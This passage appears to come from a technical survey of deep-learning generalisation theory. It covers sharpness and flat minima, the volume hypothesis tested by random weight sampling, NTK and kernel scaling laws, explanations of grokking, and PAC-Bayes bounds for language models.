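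The usual argument for the optimiser, given in the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), is that networks often generalise without explicit regularisation, so the training algorithm must supply the preference for solutions that generalise. But the architecture could supply it too, which is the idea behind the volume hypothesis. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) defines this as the claim that, among weights with no training errors, those with low test error take up a large volume. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) uses the same name for the claim that gradient descent tends to find minima of large volume, which are flat. The first definition applies below.

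### Batch size and sharpness

Keskar and colleagues (2017) found that networks trained with larger batches ended in sharper minima and made more errors on new data. Louis (2025), in *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs*, puts the loss of accuracy at up to about 5%. A natural explanation is that small batches give noisier gradients, and the noise pushes the weights out of sharp minima.

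Louis adds that the effect can disappear when experimenters also adjust the learning rate. This fits a result by Jastrzębski and colleagues, as reported in *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025), that sharpness is correlated with the ratio of learning rate to batch size. SGD's noise grows with this ratio, so multiplying the batch size by eight at a fixed learning rate makes training much less noisy. Because batch size changes the noise, the sharpness and the test error together, Keskar's comparison cannot show that sharpness causes the change in test error.

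### The same function at a sharper minimum

Dinh and colleagues (2017) objected that sharpness depends both on the function a network computes and on how its weights represent that function. For example, the one-neuron network $f = w_2\,\mathrm{relu}(w_1x)$ can be trained on a single input of 1, with a target of 1 and the loss $\frac12(f-1)^2$. The weights $(w_1, w_2) = (1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ give the same output for every input.

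| Quantity | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature in $w_1$, equal to $w_2^2$ | 1 | 0.01 |
| Curvature in $w_2$, equal to $w_1^2$ | 1 | 100 |
| Sum of curvatures | 2 | 100.01 |
| Squared length of the weights | 2 | 100.01 |
| Sum of curvature × squared weight | 2 | 2 |

The curvature in $w_2$ rises a hundredfold without any change in test error. Larger scaling factors would raise it without limit, and the same rescaling works in any ReLU network. Raw sharpness therefore cannot determine how well a function generalises.

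One reply is to use a measure that rescaling does not affect, such as the one in the last row of the table. It multiplies the curvature for each weight by the square of that weight, so it shows how much the loss rises when each weight changes by a given percentage.

Neyshabur and colleagues (2017) replied that sharpness should be combined with the norm of the weights, and justified this with a PAC-Bayes bound. Suppose the posterior is a Gaussian around the trained weights $w$ with variance $s^2$ in every direction, and the prior has the same variance but is centred on zero. The random changes raise the average training loss by about $s^2T/2$, where $T$ is the sum of the curvatures. The KL term is $\|w\|^2/2s^2$. A flat minimum allows a large $s$, which makes the KL term small. With $m$ examples, the best choice of $s$ gives

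$$\min_{s}\left[\frac{s^2T}{2}+\frac{\|w\|^2}{2ms^2}\right] = \|w\|\sqrt{\frac{T}{m}},$$

apart from a small correction for choosing $s$ after seeing the data. Sharpness and norm thus enter as a product. In networks whose normalisation layers cancel the overall scale, multiplying every weight by 10 divides the curvatures by 100 and leaves this product unchanged. It does not remove the problem in the table, where the product is 50 times larger for (10, 0.1). For that, one has to search for the best rescaling, as Rouchouse and colleagues do, or adjust for each weight separately.

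Training may also never reach the rescaled weights. Under gradient flow, $w_1^2-w_2^2$ stays constant in this network. It is 0 at (1, 1) and 99.99 at (10, 0.1), so training from weights of similar size cannot end at the second pair. Sharpness could still predict test error among networks trained from similar starting points. According to *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that a minimum should be equally flat for each weight, as well as flat overall. The minimum at (10, 0.1) is flatter for one weight than for the other.

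Generalisation in linear models is harder to explain by flatness, because their curvature under squared loss is the same everywhere. In the earlier two-weight example, all the exact fits are equally flat, yet they give different predictions on the same new input. We therefore can't use sharpness to choose between them, although their norms differ.

### Does flatness cause generalisation?

If flatness lowers test error, an optimiser that seeks flat minima should improve accuracy. Foret and colleagues (2021) designed sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) to seek such minima. SAM minimises the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights, whereas local entropy averages over nearby weights. Each update computes the gradient, takes a step of length $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient again there, and applies this second gradient to the original weights.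 Near a minimum whose largest curvature is $\lambda$, the highest nearby loss is about $\lambda\rho^2/2$ above the minimum, so SAM penalises the sharpest direction.

Foret and colleagues reported that SAM improved accuracy on several image datasets, which shows that the algorithm is useful, but not that flatness is the reason. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that networks trained with weight decay, data augmentation or SAM often reached sharper minima than networks trained without them. The sharper networks could also be more accurate and better calibrated. In simpler experiments on artificial data, making the boundary between two classes tighter increased sharpness even when the network generalised perfectly. A function that has to change quickly near its training points may need a sharp minimum.

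Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) measured sharpness in modern image and language models, using definitions that account for rescaling. Sharpness predicted test error poorly and often correlated with training settings such as the learning rate instead. In several cases, sharper models did better on data from a different distribution. The correlation that Keskar and colleagues found can therefore weaken or reverse when other settings vary, even with a better definition of sharpness.

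Wen and colleagues (2023) proved that whether the flattest minima generalise can depend on whether the network has bias terms. Their inputs are strings of +1s and −1s, and the label is the product of two coordinates. In a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms, all the flattest solutions that fit the training data exactly generalise. If the first layer has bias terms, some of the flattest solutions still generalise, but at least one fails on every unseen input.

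This is possible because flatness depends only on the training inputs. At an exact fit under squared loss, the sum of the curvatures equals the average squared length of the network's gradient at those inputs. Two networks can have the same gradients there and behave differently elsewhere, unless the architecture links each network's outputs on other inputs to its outputs on the training inputs. Bias terms weaken this link by letting a neuron respond to very few inputs.

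*Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) extends the counterexamples to convex problems, which have no bad local minima. It constructs cases in which flat minimisers fail to generalise while sharp ones generalise perfectly. In other cases, SAM generalises poorly even though the loss is smooth and an exact fit exists. The paper also notes that in some of Wen's examples SAM generalised well although other flat minima did not, so SAM's benefit cannot come from flatness alone.

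Constructed cases do not show how often flatness fails to predict generalisation in practice, and *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the link between the two fairly robust despite the counterexamples. The link holds in many comparisons that vary batch size or noise. But regularisers can improve accuracy while increasing sharpness, so flatness is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation.

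### Training without SGD's noise

Geiping and colleagues (2022) tested whether the random choice of batches matters. They trained modern networks on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 training images, using the gradient of the whole training set at every step. With an explicit regulariser to replace the effect of the noise, the networks reached accuracy comparable to that of SGD. Random batches are therefore unnecessary on this dataset, but some regularising effect may still be needed. The experiment also provides little evidence about gradient descent itself, since both methods follow gradients.

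*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* compared a wider range of optimisers, training VGG13, a convolutional network, with 11 gradient-based methods and two gradient-free ones. Their test accuracies differed, but all the networks generalised far better than a linear model. This suggests that much of the tendency to find good solutions does not depend on a particular optimiser, though any method that improves the weights in small steps could still have a bias of its own.

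### Guessing the weights

Random sampling removes that bias. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, used a method called Guess and Check, which draws all the weights at random and repeats until a network makes no training errors. The chance of finding a particular kind of exact fit therefore depends only on the volume it occupies in weight space.

Chiang and colleagues used LeNet, with more than 10,000 weights, on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with only 2 to 32 training images. Such a network can fit the training images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images. Yet they found that the guessed networks had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained by SGD. They concluded that the implicit bias of gradient descent is not needed to explain generalisation.

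The size of the training set limits this conclusion. Random labelling in two classes gets all 16 images right once in 65,536 tries, and all 32 images right once in about 4 billion. Networks do better than random labelling when the task is simple, but the number of tries still grows exponentially with the number of images. For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues used search methods that change the weights in steps. They acknowledge that those results do not directly support the volume hypothesis.

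The comparison also depended on sorting the networks by training loss, after adjusting for the size of the weights. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that SGD would do much better without this sorting, because most guessed networks have a higher loss. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the starting weights mattered too. They trained 2,000 LeNets on 16 images of zeros and sevens. With starting weights drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, as in the original experiment, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and guessing averaged 82.8%. With a standard, smaller initialisation, SGD reached 96.3%, while guessing did not improve.

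The starting scale affects only SGD because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network leaves its classifications unchanged. Large weights produce large outputs, so once SGD classifies the training images correctly, the loss is close to zero and training almost stops, leaving the boundary between the classes close to some of the images. Peleg and Hein also started well-initialised SGD from guessed networks that already fitted the data, and it improved their test accuracy in almost all cases, so gradient descent does have a helpful bias in this setting.

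They then separated the effects of width and depth, using LeNet, fully connected networks and small residual networks on at most 32 MNIST or 24 CIFAR-10 images.

- Wider networks trained by SGD were more accurate, while guessed networks stayed about the same. The chance that random weights fit the data did not change with width either. The benefit of width therefore came from SGD, which found solutions with larger margins.
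- Deeper guessed networks were less accurate and harder to find. SGD also became less accurate with depth, or stayed level. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the architecture, since both methods followed a similar trend.

They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, because deep networks do well on large datasets.

### Why random weights can favour simple functions

Valle-Pérez, Mingard and Louis explain why architecture could matter so much even though a network can represent very many functions. Let $P(f)$, the prior in the function-based bound, be the probability that random weights produce the function $f$. Noise-free training data only rule functions out, so under random sampling any preference among the functions that fit the data exactly comes from $P(f)$. Valle-Pérez and his colleagues sampled small networks that take strings of bits as input and found that $P(f)$ falls roughly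 exponentially as the complexity of $f$ rises.

A perceptron without a bias term shows how uneven these probabilities can be. Louis cites a proof that, for suitable random weights, the number of inputs on which it outputs 1 is equally likely to take any possible value. With seven-bit inputs, that number ranges from 0 to 127, since the all-zero string always gives 0. The function that outputs 0 everywhere therefore has a probability of 1/128, although it is one of about $3\times10^{38}$ Boolean functions on those inputs.

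Simple functions predict well only if the task is simple too. As evidence that it often is, Louis cites an estimate that MNIST digits, with 784 pixels each, vary in only about 15 effective dimensions. Deep networks with the tanh activation function lose their preference for simple functions when their random weights are large enough to make the outputs chaotic. According to Pakman and colleagues, Mingard and co-authors found in 2025 that weakening the preference this way also harmed generalisation. This is better evidence of causation than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed the preference themselves, although larger weights can also affect training.

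The argument also requires SGD to reach functions about as often as random sampling would. Mingard and colleagues (2021) found the two frequencies similar, but they estimated the sampling probabilities with the infinite-width approximation. Peleg and Hein object that this approximation does not apply to practical networks, and their own results show a large difference at 16 images.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a guarantee for random exact fits without that approximation. Their networks have width $W$, depth $D$ and continuous weights drawn uniformly from a bounded range. They assume that a smaller ReLU network, of width $w$ and depth $d$, already gives the correct outputs to within a tolerance. The probability that a random exact fit is wrong by more than the tolerance on a new input is then at most of order

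$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, ignoring logarithms and the input and output dimensions.

The proof counts how many ways the large network can contain the small one. Some neurons copy the small network, and their weights to the extra neurons are tiny. Negative biases then keep the extra neurons at zero, so the extra neurons' outgoing weights can take any value. With $w=10$ and $W=1{,}000$, only about 10,000 of the million weights between two hidden layers are constrained, so the copies fill a comparatively large volume. A network with true error $t$ fits $n$ random examples with probability at most about $e^{-tn}$, so with enough data the volume of bad fits becomes much smaller than that of the copies.

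The guarantee is still far from useful at practical sizes. Suppose a network has 10 layers of 1,000 neurons, about 9 million weights, and a network with 2 layers of 10 neurons can do the same task. With 10 inputs between −1 and 1, weights in the same range and a tolerance of 0.01, the bound drops below 1 only after nearly 6 million examples, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1. The bound also doubles when the width doubles, so it explains why extra neurons need not be disastrous but not why they help. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels is wrong, the error bound is of order $W\epsilon$, so at a width of 1,000 it is useful only if fewer than one label in 1,000 is wrong. Madhow and Wang report no experiments and describe their learning rule as unrealistic.

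Width can even remove the preference for simple functions. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, in which a product of weight matrices must recover a simple matrix from a few measurements of it. It proves that random weights that fit the measurements exactly recover the matrix less well as width increases and better as depth increases. Each entry of a product of two very wide random matrices is a sum of many independent terms, so the entries become nearly independent and the measured ones give almost no information about the rest. Peleg and Hein measured the opposite effect of depth in image classifiers, so neither result gives a general rule.

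### How more data change the comparison

Results from small training sets may not hold for large ones. Suppose random weights have a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a bad function with 30% error, and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing a good function with 1% error. The bad function fits each extra example with probability 0.7, and the good one with probability 0.99. After 10 examples, the bad function is 31 times more likely on average. After 20 the two are about equally likely, and after 40 the good function is about 1,000 times more likely. Random sampling can therefore fail on small datasets and succeed on larger ones with the same architecture.

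Measurements on MNIST fit this explanation. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* compares networks trained on different numbers of images, using the loss on the same 60 images to measure the volume around each solution. All the networks fitted those 60 images almost perfectly. The one trained on them alone had the largest volume, while those trained on more data had smaller volumes and better test accuracy. So good solutions already existed with 60 images, but they were sharp and hard to find. More data makes them easier to find by ruling out the larger regions that generalise worse.

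Pakman and colleagues tested the volume hypothesis with 30, 300 and 600 training images from all ten classes of MNIST and FashionMNIST. Guessing weights at random is impractical here, because a random labelling of 30 images in ten classes is correct once in $10^{30}$ tries. They instead used the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics. It changes a few weights at a time and becomes less likely to accept a move to any combination of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. This correction lets it reach rare combinations, and the size of the correction for each combination gives an estimate of its volume.

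Their three convolutional networks had between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. The advantage of gradient-based training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. This helps reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues (2026), who used larger datasets and a related sampling method. In many of Yang and colleagues' models, typical networks that fit the training data exactly generalised at least as well as those trained with highly tuned SGD, although in one example their advantage over SGD disappeared when the networks were wide.

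The trend supports the architecture as the explanation at larger sample sizes, but 600 images are only 1% of MNIST's training set, and ordinary networks do not have binary weights. The trend also does not show that the gap closes on harder datasets, where learned features give networks an advantage over fixed kernels.

### What each theory needs

A PAC-Bayes bound is valid whichever explanation is right. But the function-based bound of Valle-Pérez and Louis explains generalisation only if the architecture favours functions that suit the task and SGD chooses among exact fits roughly as random sampling does. Dziugaite and Roy's bound requires a sizeable region of good weights around the trained network, but it doesn't require flatness to cause the low error.

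NTK theory relies on both the architecture and gradient descent, but not on random batches. The architecture determines the kernel, and gradient descent converges to the exact fit closest to the starting weights. The theory does not rely on flatness, because the linearised network's squared loss has the same curvature at every exact fit.

The linear models of double descent depend still more on how training chooses a solution. In the isotropic example with twice as many weights as training examples, the minimum-norm fit, which gradient descent finds, had an excess error of 3.5. Suppose the weights are instead drawn at random from a Gaussian with the same expected squared length as the true weights, 5, and only exact fits are kept. Each draw then equals the minimum-norm fit plus a random part that has no effect on the training data. This part adds $5\times(1-\frac12)=2.5$ to the average error,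 which makes it 6.0, worse than always predicting zero. Averaging the predictions of many draws would bring the error back to 3.5.

Mean-field theory's explanation of generalisation depends on gradient descent moving neurons in useful directions, since its largest-margin solution requires training both layers. If randomly chosen networks that fit the training data exactly generalised equally well, the theory could still describe training correctly but would no longer be needed to explain generalisation. Entropy-SGD is the only one of the five whose explanation depends on flatness itself lowering test error.

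### Separating the three explanations

Researchers could take one architecture and compare networks that fit the training data exactly, found by random sampling, full-batch gradient descent, SGD and SAM. They would tune the initialisation and learning rate of each training method, and use training sets from 100 to at least 10,000 images. For random sampling, they would report the accuracy of both single networks and their averaged predictions, since the linear example shows how much these can differ. They would also compare networks with equal sharpness, using a measure that doesn't change when the weights are rescaled.

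If the architecture is responsible, single sampled networks should match SGD once there are enough data, and weakening the preference for simple functions should hurt every method. If gradient descent is responsible, its advantage should remain on large datasets and among equally flat networks. If flatness is responsible, equally flat networks should have similar test errors whatever their source, and changing flatness alone should change the error. The main obstacle to testing these predictions is sampling. Pakman and colleagues sampled networks with binary weights using at most 600 images, and their method would first need to work for continuous weights and thousands of images.

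## How the theories fare on delayed generalisation and scaling

Two regularities became prominent after most of these theories appeared. In grokking, a network's test accuracy rises long after the network has fitted its training data. Under power-law scaling, each tenfold increase in data divides the test error by about the same factor. A strong theory would predict the delay or the factor from quantities known before training.

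### The modular-arithmetic experiment

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in tables of operations such as division modulo 97, where numbers that differ by a multiple of 97 count as equal. For example, 3 divided by 2 is 50, because 2 × 50 = 97 + 3. The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so they had no information about order or digits. For division, they trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 weights on half of the table's 9,312 equations and tested it on the rest.

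In one run using the Adam optimiser without weight decay, training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Test accuracy was barely better than chance until about step 100,000 and came close to 100% only near step 1,000,000.

The delay depends strongly on the amount of data. In a similar task with permutations of five objects, when about 25–30% of the table was used for training, each 1% cut in the training data raised the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40–50%. The time to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose together. Weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalise, compared with most other changes to training. Networks trained on one operation, $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97, never generalised in the time allowed, even with 95% of the table.

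### What a fixed kernel predicts

For modular addition, we can work out what an infinitely wide, fully connected network predicts if its NTK stays fixed. The usual input has one coordinate for each possible first number and one for each possible second number, with a 1 in the two that apply and 0 elsewhere. Two pairs of numbers can match in both positions, in one or in neither. The kernel depends only on the lengths of the inputs and the angle between them, so it takes only three values.

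For an unseen pair $(a,b)$, the score of each answer is therefore a constant, plus a term from training pairs that start with $a$, plus a term from those that end with $b$. Each answer occurs once in every row and column of the addition table, so at best these terms rule out the answers already seen in training in row $a$ or column $b$. When training uses half of the table modulo 97, about 25 of the 97 answers remain, and the scores do not show which is right.

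*Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that any kernel method that treats all the numbers alike needs a constant fraction of all possible examples to reach a small error, however large the modulus. It also shows that the NTK of a moderately wide network can fit the training set exactly. A fixed kernel thus predicts the first stage of grokking, with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy, but not the later rise in test accuracy. In the paper's experiments with two-layer networks, the NTK hardly changed until the networks had fitted the training data, then changed drastically.

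To explain the second stage, Mohamadi and colleagues study networks that fit the data with a large margin relative to their largest weight. For a modulus $p$, such networks generalise from a fraction of the table of order $p^{-1/3}$, ignoring logarithms. If the unknown constant is 1, that fraction is about 22% for $p=97$ and 10% for $p=997$. The proof uses a PAC-Bayes bound to explain why such a network predicts well, but it doesn't explain how many steps training takes to find one.

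### From lazy training to learned features

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, argue that the delay occurs when a network starts in the lazy regime and learns features late. Their simplest network has one hidden layer and the output

$$f(x) = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N\left(h_i+\frac{\epsilon}{2}h_i^2\right),\qquad h_i=w_i\cdot x,$$

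and the target is a quadratic function of the input's position along one hidden direction. With $D$ input dimensions, the initial NTK has eigenvalues of $1/D$ for linear functions and $2\epsilon/D^2$ for quadratic ones.

When $D=100$ and $\epsilon=0.25$, the eigenvalues are 0.01 and 0.00005, so the kernel fits linear functions 200 times faster. The target has no linear part, so test error rises at first. Kernel regression would need about $D^2/2\epsilon=20{,}000$ examples to learn the target, while a network whose neurons turn towards the hidden direction needs far fewer. With a sample size between these two, the network can first fit its training data with the initial kernel, then generalise only after its neurons have turned.

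The output scale $\alpha$ controls how soon this happens, because a larger scale makes training lazier. Raising $\alpha$ lengthened the delay, and lowering $\alpha$ removed it. Changing $\alpha$ had the same effect on MNIST, with the size of the starting weights held fixed, and on a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. Because these experiments changed $\alpha$ directly, they are better evidence of a cause than a correlation between grokking and changing features would be. But Kumar and colleagues do not derive the sample size or training time at which a network starts to generalise.

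A rival explanation concerns the norm of the weights. According to *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022), training loss is low for all large norms, but test loss is low only within a limited range of norms. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its data quickly but take much longer to reach the range where test loss is low. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark used this idea to induce grokking on images, language and molecules. But Kumar and colleagues found grokking on addition modulo 23 without weight decay, while the norm of the weights was rising. They argue that large starting weights matter because such weights make training lazy.

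Weight decay may still speed up the change from lazy to feature learning. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) derives a fast phase that ends at the lazy solution, then a slow phase that leads to the feature-learning solution, and describes weight decay as a possible trigger. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal role of the weight norm as unresolved.

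Grokking does not require learned features either. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports it in linear regression and Gaussian processes. The earlier two-weight model shows how this can happen. Suppose the true weights are (1, 2), the training example is the input (1, 2) with target 5, and the weights start at (−20, 10). Gradient descent soon reaches (−19, 12), which fits the example but predicts −26 for the new input (2, 1), where the right answer is 4. Weight decay of 0.1% per step then halves the part left over from the starting weights, (−20, 10), about every 700 steps. The prediction for the new input drifts towards 4, while the model still fits the training example almost perfectly.

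Grokking therefore needs only a fast process that fits the training data and a slower one that improves predictions on unseen data. In modular addition, the evidence suggests that the slower process is feature learning. The order can also be reversed, as in Montanari and Urbani's mean-field model, where the network learns the pattern first and overfits later.

### Grokking as a phase transition

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) use a mean-field calculation in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* to explain why the change can be abrupt. They study networks trained with random noise until the distribution of the weights settles. In their first model, the target is a linear function of a hidden direction plus a cubic correction, and they follow each neuron's overlap with that direction.

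With little data or much noise, the overlaps cluster around zero. As the data increase or the noise falls, overlaps near 1 and −1 become equally probable, and some neurons jump to these values while others stay near zero. Rubin and colleagues compare the neurons that jump to droplets forming in vapour. With still more data, all the neurons align with the hidden direction. This is a first-order transition, in which the favoured state jumps instead of growing smoothly from zero.

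The simulations started with 150 input dimensions, 700 neurons and 3,000 examples. The networks began to learn the cubic part of the target when the noise level fell below about 0.18, and this change became sharper as the researchers scaled the system up. A fixed kernel would need roughly half a million examples to learn the cubic part. The networks need far fewer because the linear part of the target reveals the hidden direction, as lower-degree terms do in staircase functions.

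This calculation predicts a jump as the noise, sample size or width changes, but not a delay in training steps. It also replaces sums over training examples with averages over all inputs, which removes the gap between training and test error. For modular addition, it uses the entire addition table, so there are no unseen pairs. Rubin and colleagues report separate experiments with finite datasets in which the gap appears.

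Other researchers describe grokking as slow relaxation, like that of a glass, instead of a phase transition. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) points out that delayed generalisation and a sharp change in representations are not enough to establish the type of transition. It proposes varying the system's size, measuring the representations and ruling out a smooth crossover before testing the order of the transition. Huang and Deng conclude that the change from lazy training to feature learning is sharp in some models but not in others.

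### Are grokking and double descent one phenomenon?

Davies, Langosco and Krueger proposed in 2023 that grokking and double descent both arise because networks learn patterns of different complexity at different speeds. In the modular-division experiment, the test loss rose between about 100 and 100,000 steps and then fell again, which gives some support to this idea.

Power and colleagues suspected that delayed generalisation and double descent were distinct. In some of their runs, the second fall in loss came tens of thousands of passes after the training loss had become very small, and test accuracy had no peak and dip. Nakkiran and colleagues hypothesised that the critical region for double descent lies where training can only just fit the data. The division network passed that point within 1,000 steps, but its test accuracy stayed close to chance for roughly another 99,000. Label noise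 also strengthens the double-descent peak, whereas the labels in the division experiment were all correct.

The linear models give another reason to separate double descent from grokking. In those models, error falls a second time because variance decreases as the model grows. In grokking, a network of fixed size moves from an exact fit that predicts badly to one that predicts well. Different learning speeds may contribute to both, but that does not make them the same phenomenon, and the double-descent formulas do not estimate how long generalisation is delayed.

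Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, attempt to explain both grokking and double descent with an NTK that changes during training. They add up how much training reduces the loss along each direction in the space of training outputs. Directions along which the loss falls form a "signal channel", and the rest form a "reservoir". Errors in the reservoir do not affect test predictions. In this account, the two phenomena have different mechanisms. Grokking occurs when the true pattern moves from the reservoir into the signal channel, and double descent occurs when noise moves between the reservoir and the signal channel.

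For squared loss, Litman and Guo prove that the change in training outputs determines the change in test outputs, even when the kernel changes substantially. But the formula linking them depends on the kernel's values throughout training, including those between training and test inputs, so one cannot use it to predict when a new network will grok. The reservoir also has limited relevance to exact fits, because it contains errors that training leaves in place, and a network that has fitted every noisy label has none left.

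Their method also leads to a new training rule, which updates a weight only when its average gradient over a batch is large compared with the variation between examples. On division modulo 97, a transformer trained on a quarter of the table reached 95% test accuracy after 5,950 steps with this rule and after 29,450 with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. The result suggests that inconsistent gradients prolong the delay, but it does not test the rest of the theory, since the rule could work for other reasons.

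The flat-minimum hypothesis behind Entropy-SGD has some qualitative support from work on delayed generalisation. Power and colleagues trained networks on the permutation task until about half had generalised, and found a rank correlation of −0.80 between sharpness and test accuracy. They tested only this task and measured sharpness after training, so the correlation does not show whether flatness came before or after good predictions. Entropy-SGD's theory gives no formula for the delay or the amount of data needed.

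### Power laws from a kernel's spectrum

NTK theory makes a definite prediction about scaling with data, which follows from the learnability formula for kernel regression. In this formula, $L_i=\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\kappa)$ is the share of mode $i$ that the model learns. Suppose that there is no noise or ridge penalty, that the kernel's eigenvalues fall as $\lambda_i=i^{-a}$ with $a>1$, and that the target's squared coefficients fall as $v_i^2=i^{-\beta}$ with $\beta>1$.

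1. The learnabilities must add up to $n$, the number of examples. They are close to 1 for early modes and close to 0 for late ones, so the change has to occur at a mode number proportional to $n$. This makes $\kappa$ proportional to $n^{-a}$.
2. The model misses most of the modes beyond $n$. Their total contribution to the error is about $\sum_{i>n} i^{-\beta}$, which is proportional to $n^{-(\beta-1)}$.
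3. For an early mode, the unlearned share is about $(i/n)^a$, up to a constant. These modes contribute about $n^{-2a}\sum_{i<n}i^{2a-\beta}$. If $\beta<2a+1$, this is also proportional to $n^{-(\beta-1)}$. If $\beta>2a+1$, the sum stays finite and the contribution falls only as $n^{-2a}$.
4. The factor in front of the error formula approaches the constant $a$, so it does not alter the exponent.

Together these steps give

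$$E \propto n^{-\min(\beta-1,\;2a)} .$$

With $\beta=1.3$, the error falls as $n^{-0.3}$, so ten times the data halves it. Cutting the error to a tenth would take about 2,150 times the data. A target whose coefficients fall faster gives a larger exponent, but only up to $2a$.

The power law fails if the labels are noisy and the model fits them exactly. The constant factor $a$ then multiplies the noise variance too, so the excess error levels off at $(a-1)$ times that variance, or half the variance when $a=1.5$. A suitable ridge penalty or early stopping avoids this leftover error.

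Spigler, Geiger and Wyart compared such predictions with results on real images in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, first released in 2019. Using Gaussian and Laplace kernels, they measured error exponents of about 0.4 on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10. The values predicted from the decay of the target's coefficients were 0.36 and 0.07. At the measured rates, ten times the data divides the error by about 2.5 on MNIST but by only about 1.3 on CIFAR-10. The prediction captures much of the difference between the datasets, though it requires an estimate of how their labels align with the kernel.

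The architecture can improve the exponent by changing the kernel. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) shows that infinitely wide convolutional networks can avoid the usual penalty for high-dimensional inputs when the target depends on small patches of the input. The networks don't need to learn new features to do this, because their convolutional design already builds the kernel from patches.

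### When feature learning changes the exponent

In *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2025), Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan present a solvable model that predicts how error falls with training time. In the lazy regime, training for time $t$ fits the modes with $\lambda_i t>1$, roughly the first $t^{1/a}$ of them. The remaining error falls as $t^{-r}$, where $r=(\beta-1)/a$.

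If $r<1$, the task is hard for the initial kernel, and feature learning raises the exponent from $r$ to $2r/(1+r)$. With $\beta=1.3$ and $a=1.5$, the exponent rises from 0.2 to 0.33, so ten times as much training divides the error by about 2.2 instead of 1.6. The exponent nearly doubles when $r$ is very small and does not change when $r\ge1$. Experiments with fully connected networks on artificial functions and convolutional networks on images supported this distinction.

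These exponents concern training time and computation, not the size of a fixed dataset. Training time and dataset size are equivalent only when each step uses new examples. Vyas and colleagues show that a kernel exponent can correctly describe how the kernel's error falls with dataset size but underestimate how fast the network's error falls.

Nobody has yet derived the scaling of large language models from their architecture and data. Simon and colleagues list predicting scaling laws among the field's open problems, and Huang and Deng write that the mechanism is still under investigation. The double-descent curve does not predict a scaling exponent for a real dataset. Entropy-SGD's theory doesn't either, because it has no formula relating the number of examples to the width of a minimum or to its test error.

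### Bounds for language models

Language models differ from the image classifiers of earlier sections because developers often train them with about one pass over the data. The models therefore do not fit every example exactly, and the loss on each new batch, measured just before the update, is an unbiased estimate of the loss on fresh text from the same source. The main puzzle is then how fast the loss falls, not why an exact fit generalises. The final model's loss on the batches used to train it can still be lower than its loss on fresh text, and a bound can limit this difference.

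The second difference is that tokens, the words or word pieces that a model predicts, are not independent. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by treating whole documents as the independent examples. It also mixes each prediction with a small uniform probability over the vocabulary, which gives the logarithmic loss an upper limit. For a compressed version of the 124-million-weight GPT-2, the paper bounds the expected loss at about 12.1 bits per token. This bound is non-vacuous, because uniform guessing among 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 15.6 bits, but it is weak, because 12.1 bits corresponds to a choice among about 4,400 equally likely tokens. The paper also reports non-vacuous bounds for models with nearly a billion weights. Larger models had better bounds, unlike in the group's earlier work on images.

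Counting documents wastes data, because a training set has far more tokens than documents. In 2024, in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi and colleagues replaced independence with a martingale argument. A martingale difference is a random quantity whose average is zero given everything that came before. The gap between the loss on the next token and its expected value, given the preceding text, has this property for any model fixed in advance. Errors can then average out over tokens even though the tokens depend on one another. For a model that takes $|h|$ bits to describe, the simplest bound is

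$$\text{expected loss} \le \text{training loss}+\Delta\sqrt{\frac{|h|\log2+\log(1/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $m$ is now the number of tokens and $\Delta$ is the range of the smoothed loss. This gave non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, with 70 billion weights. The expected loss here is an average over the contexts in the training text, with only the next token drawn afresh. A low value does not guarantee good predictions in entirely new documents.

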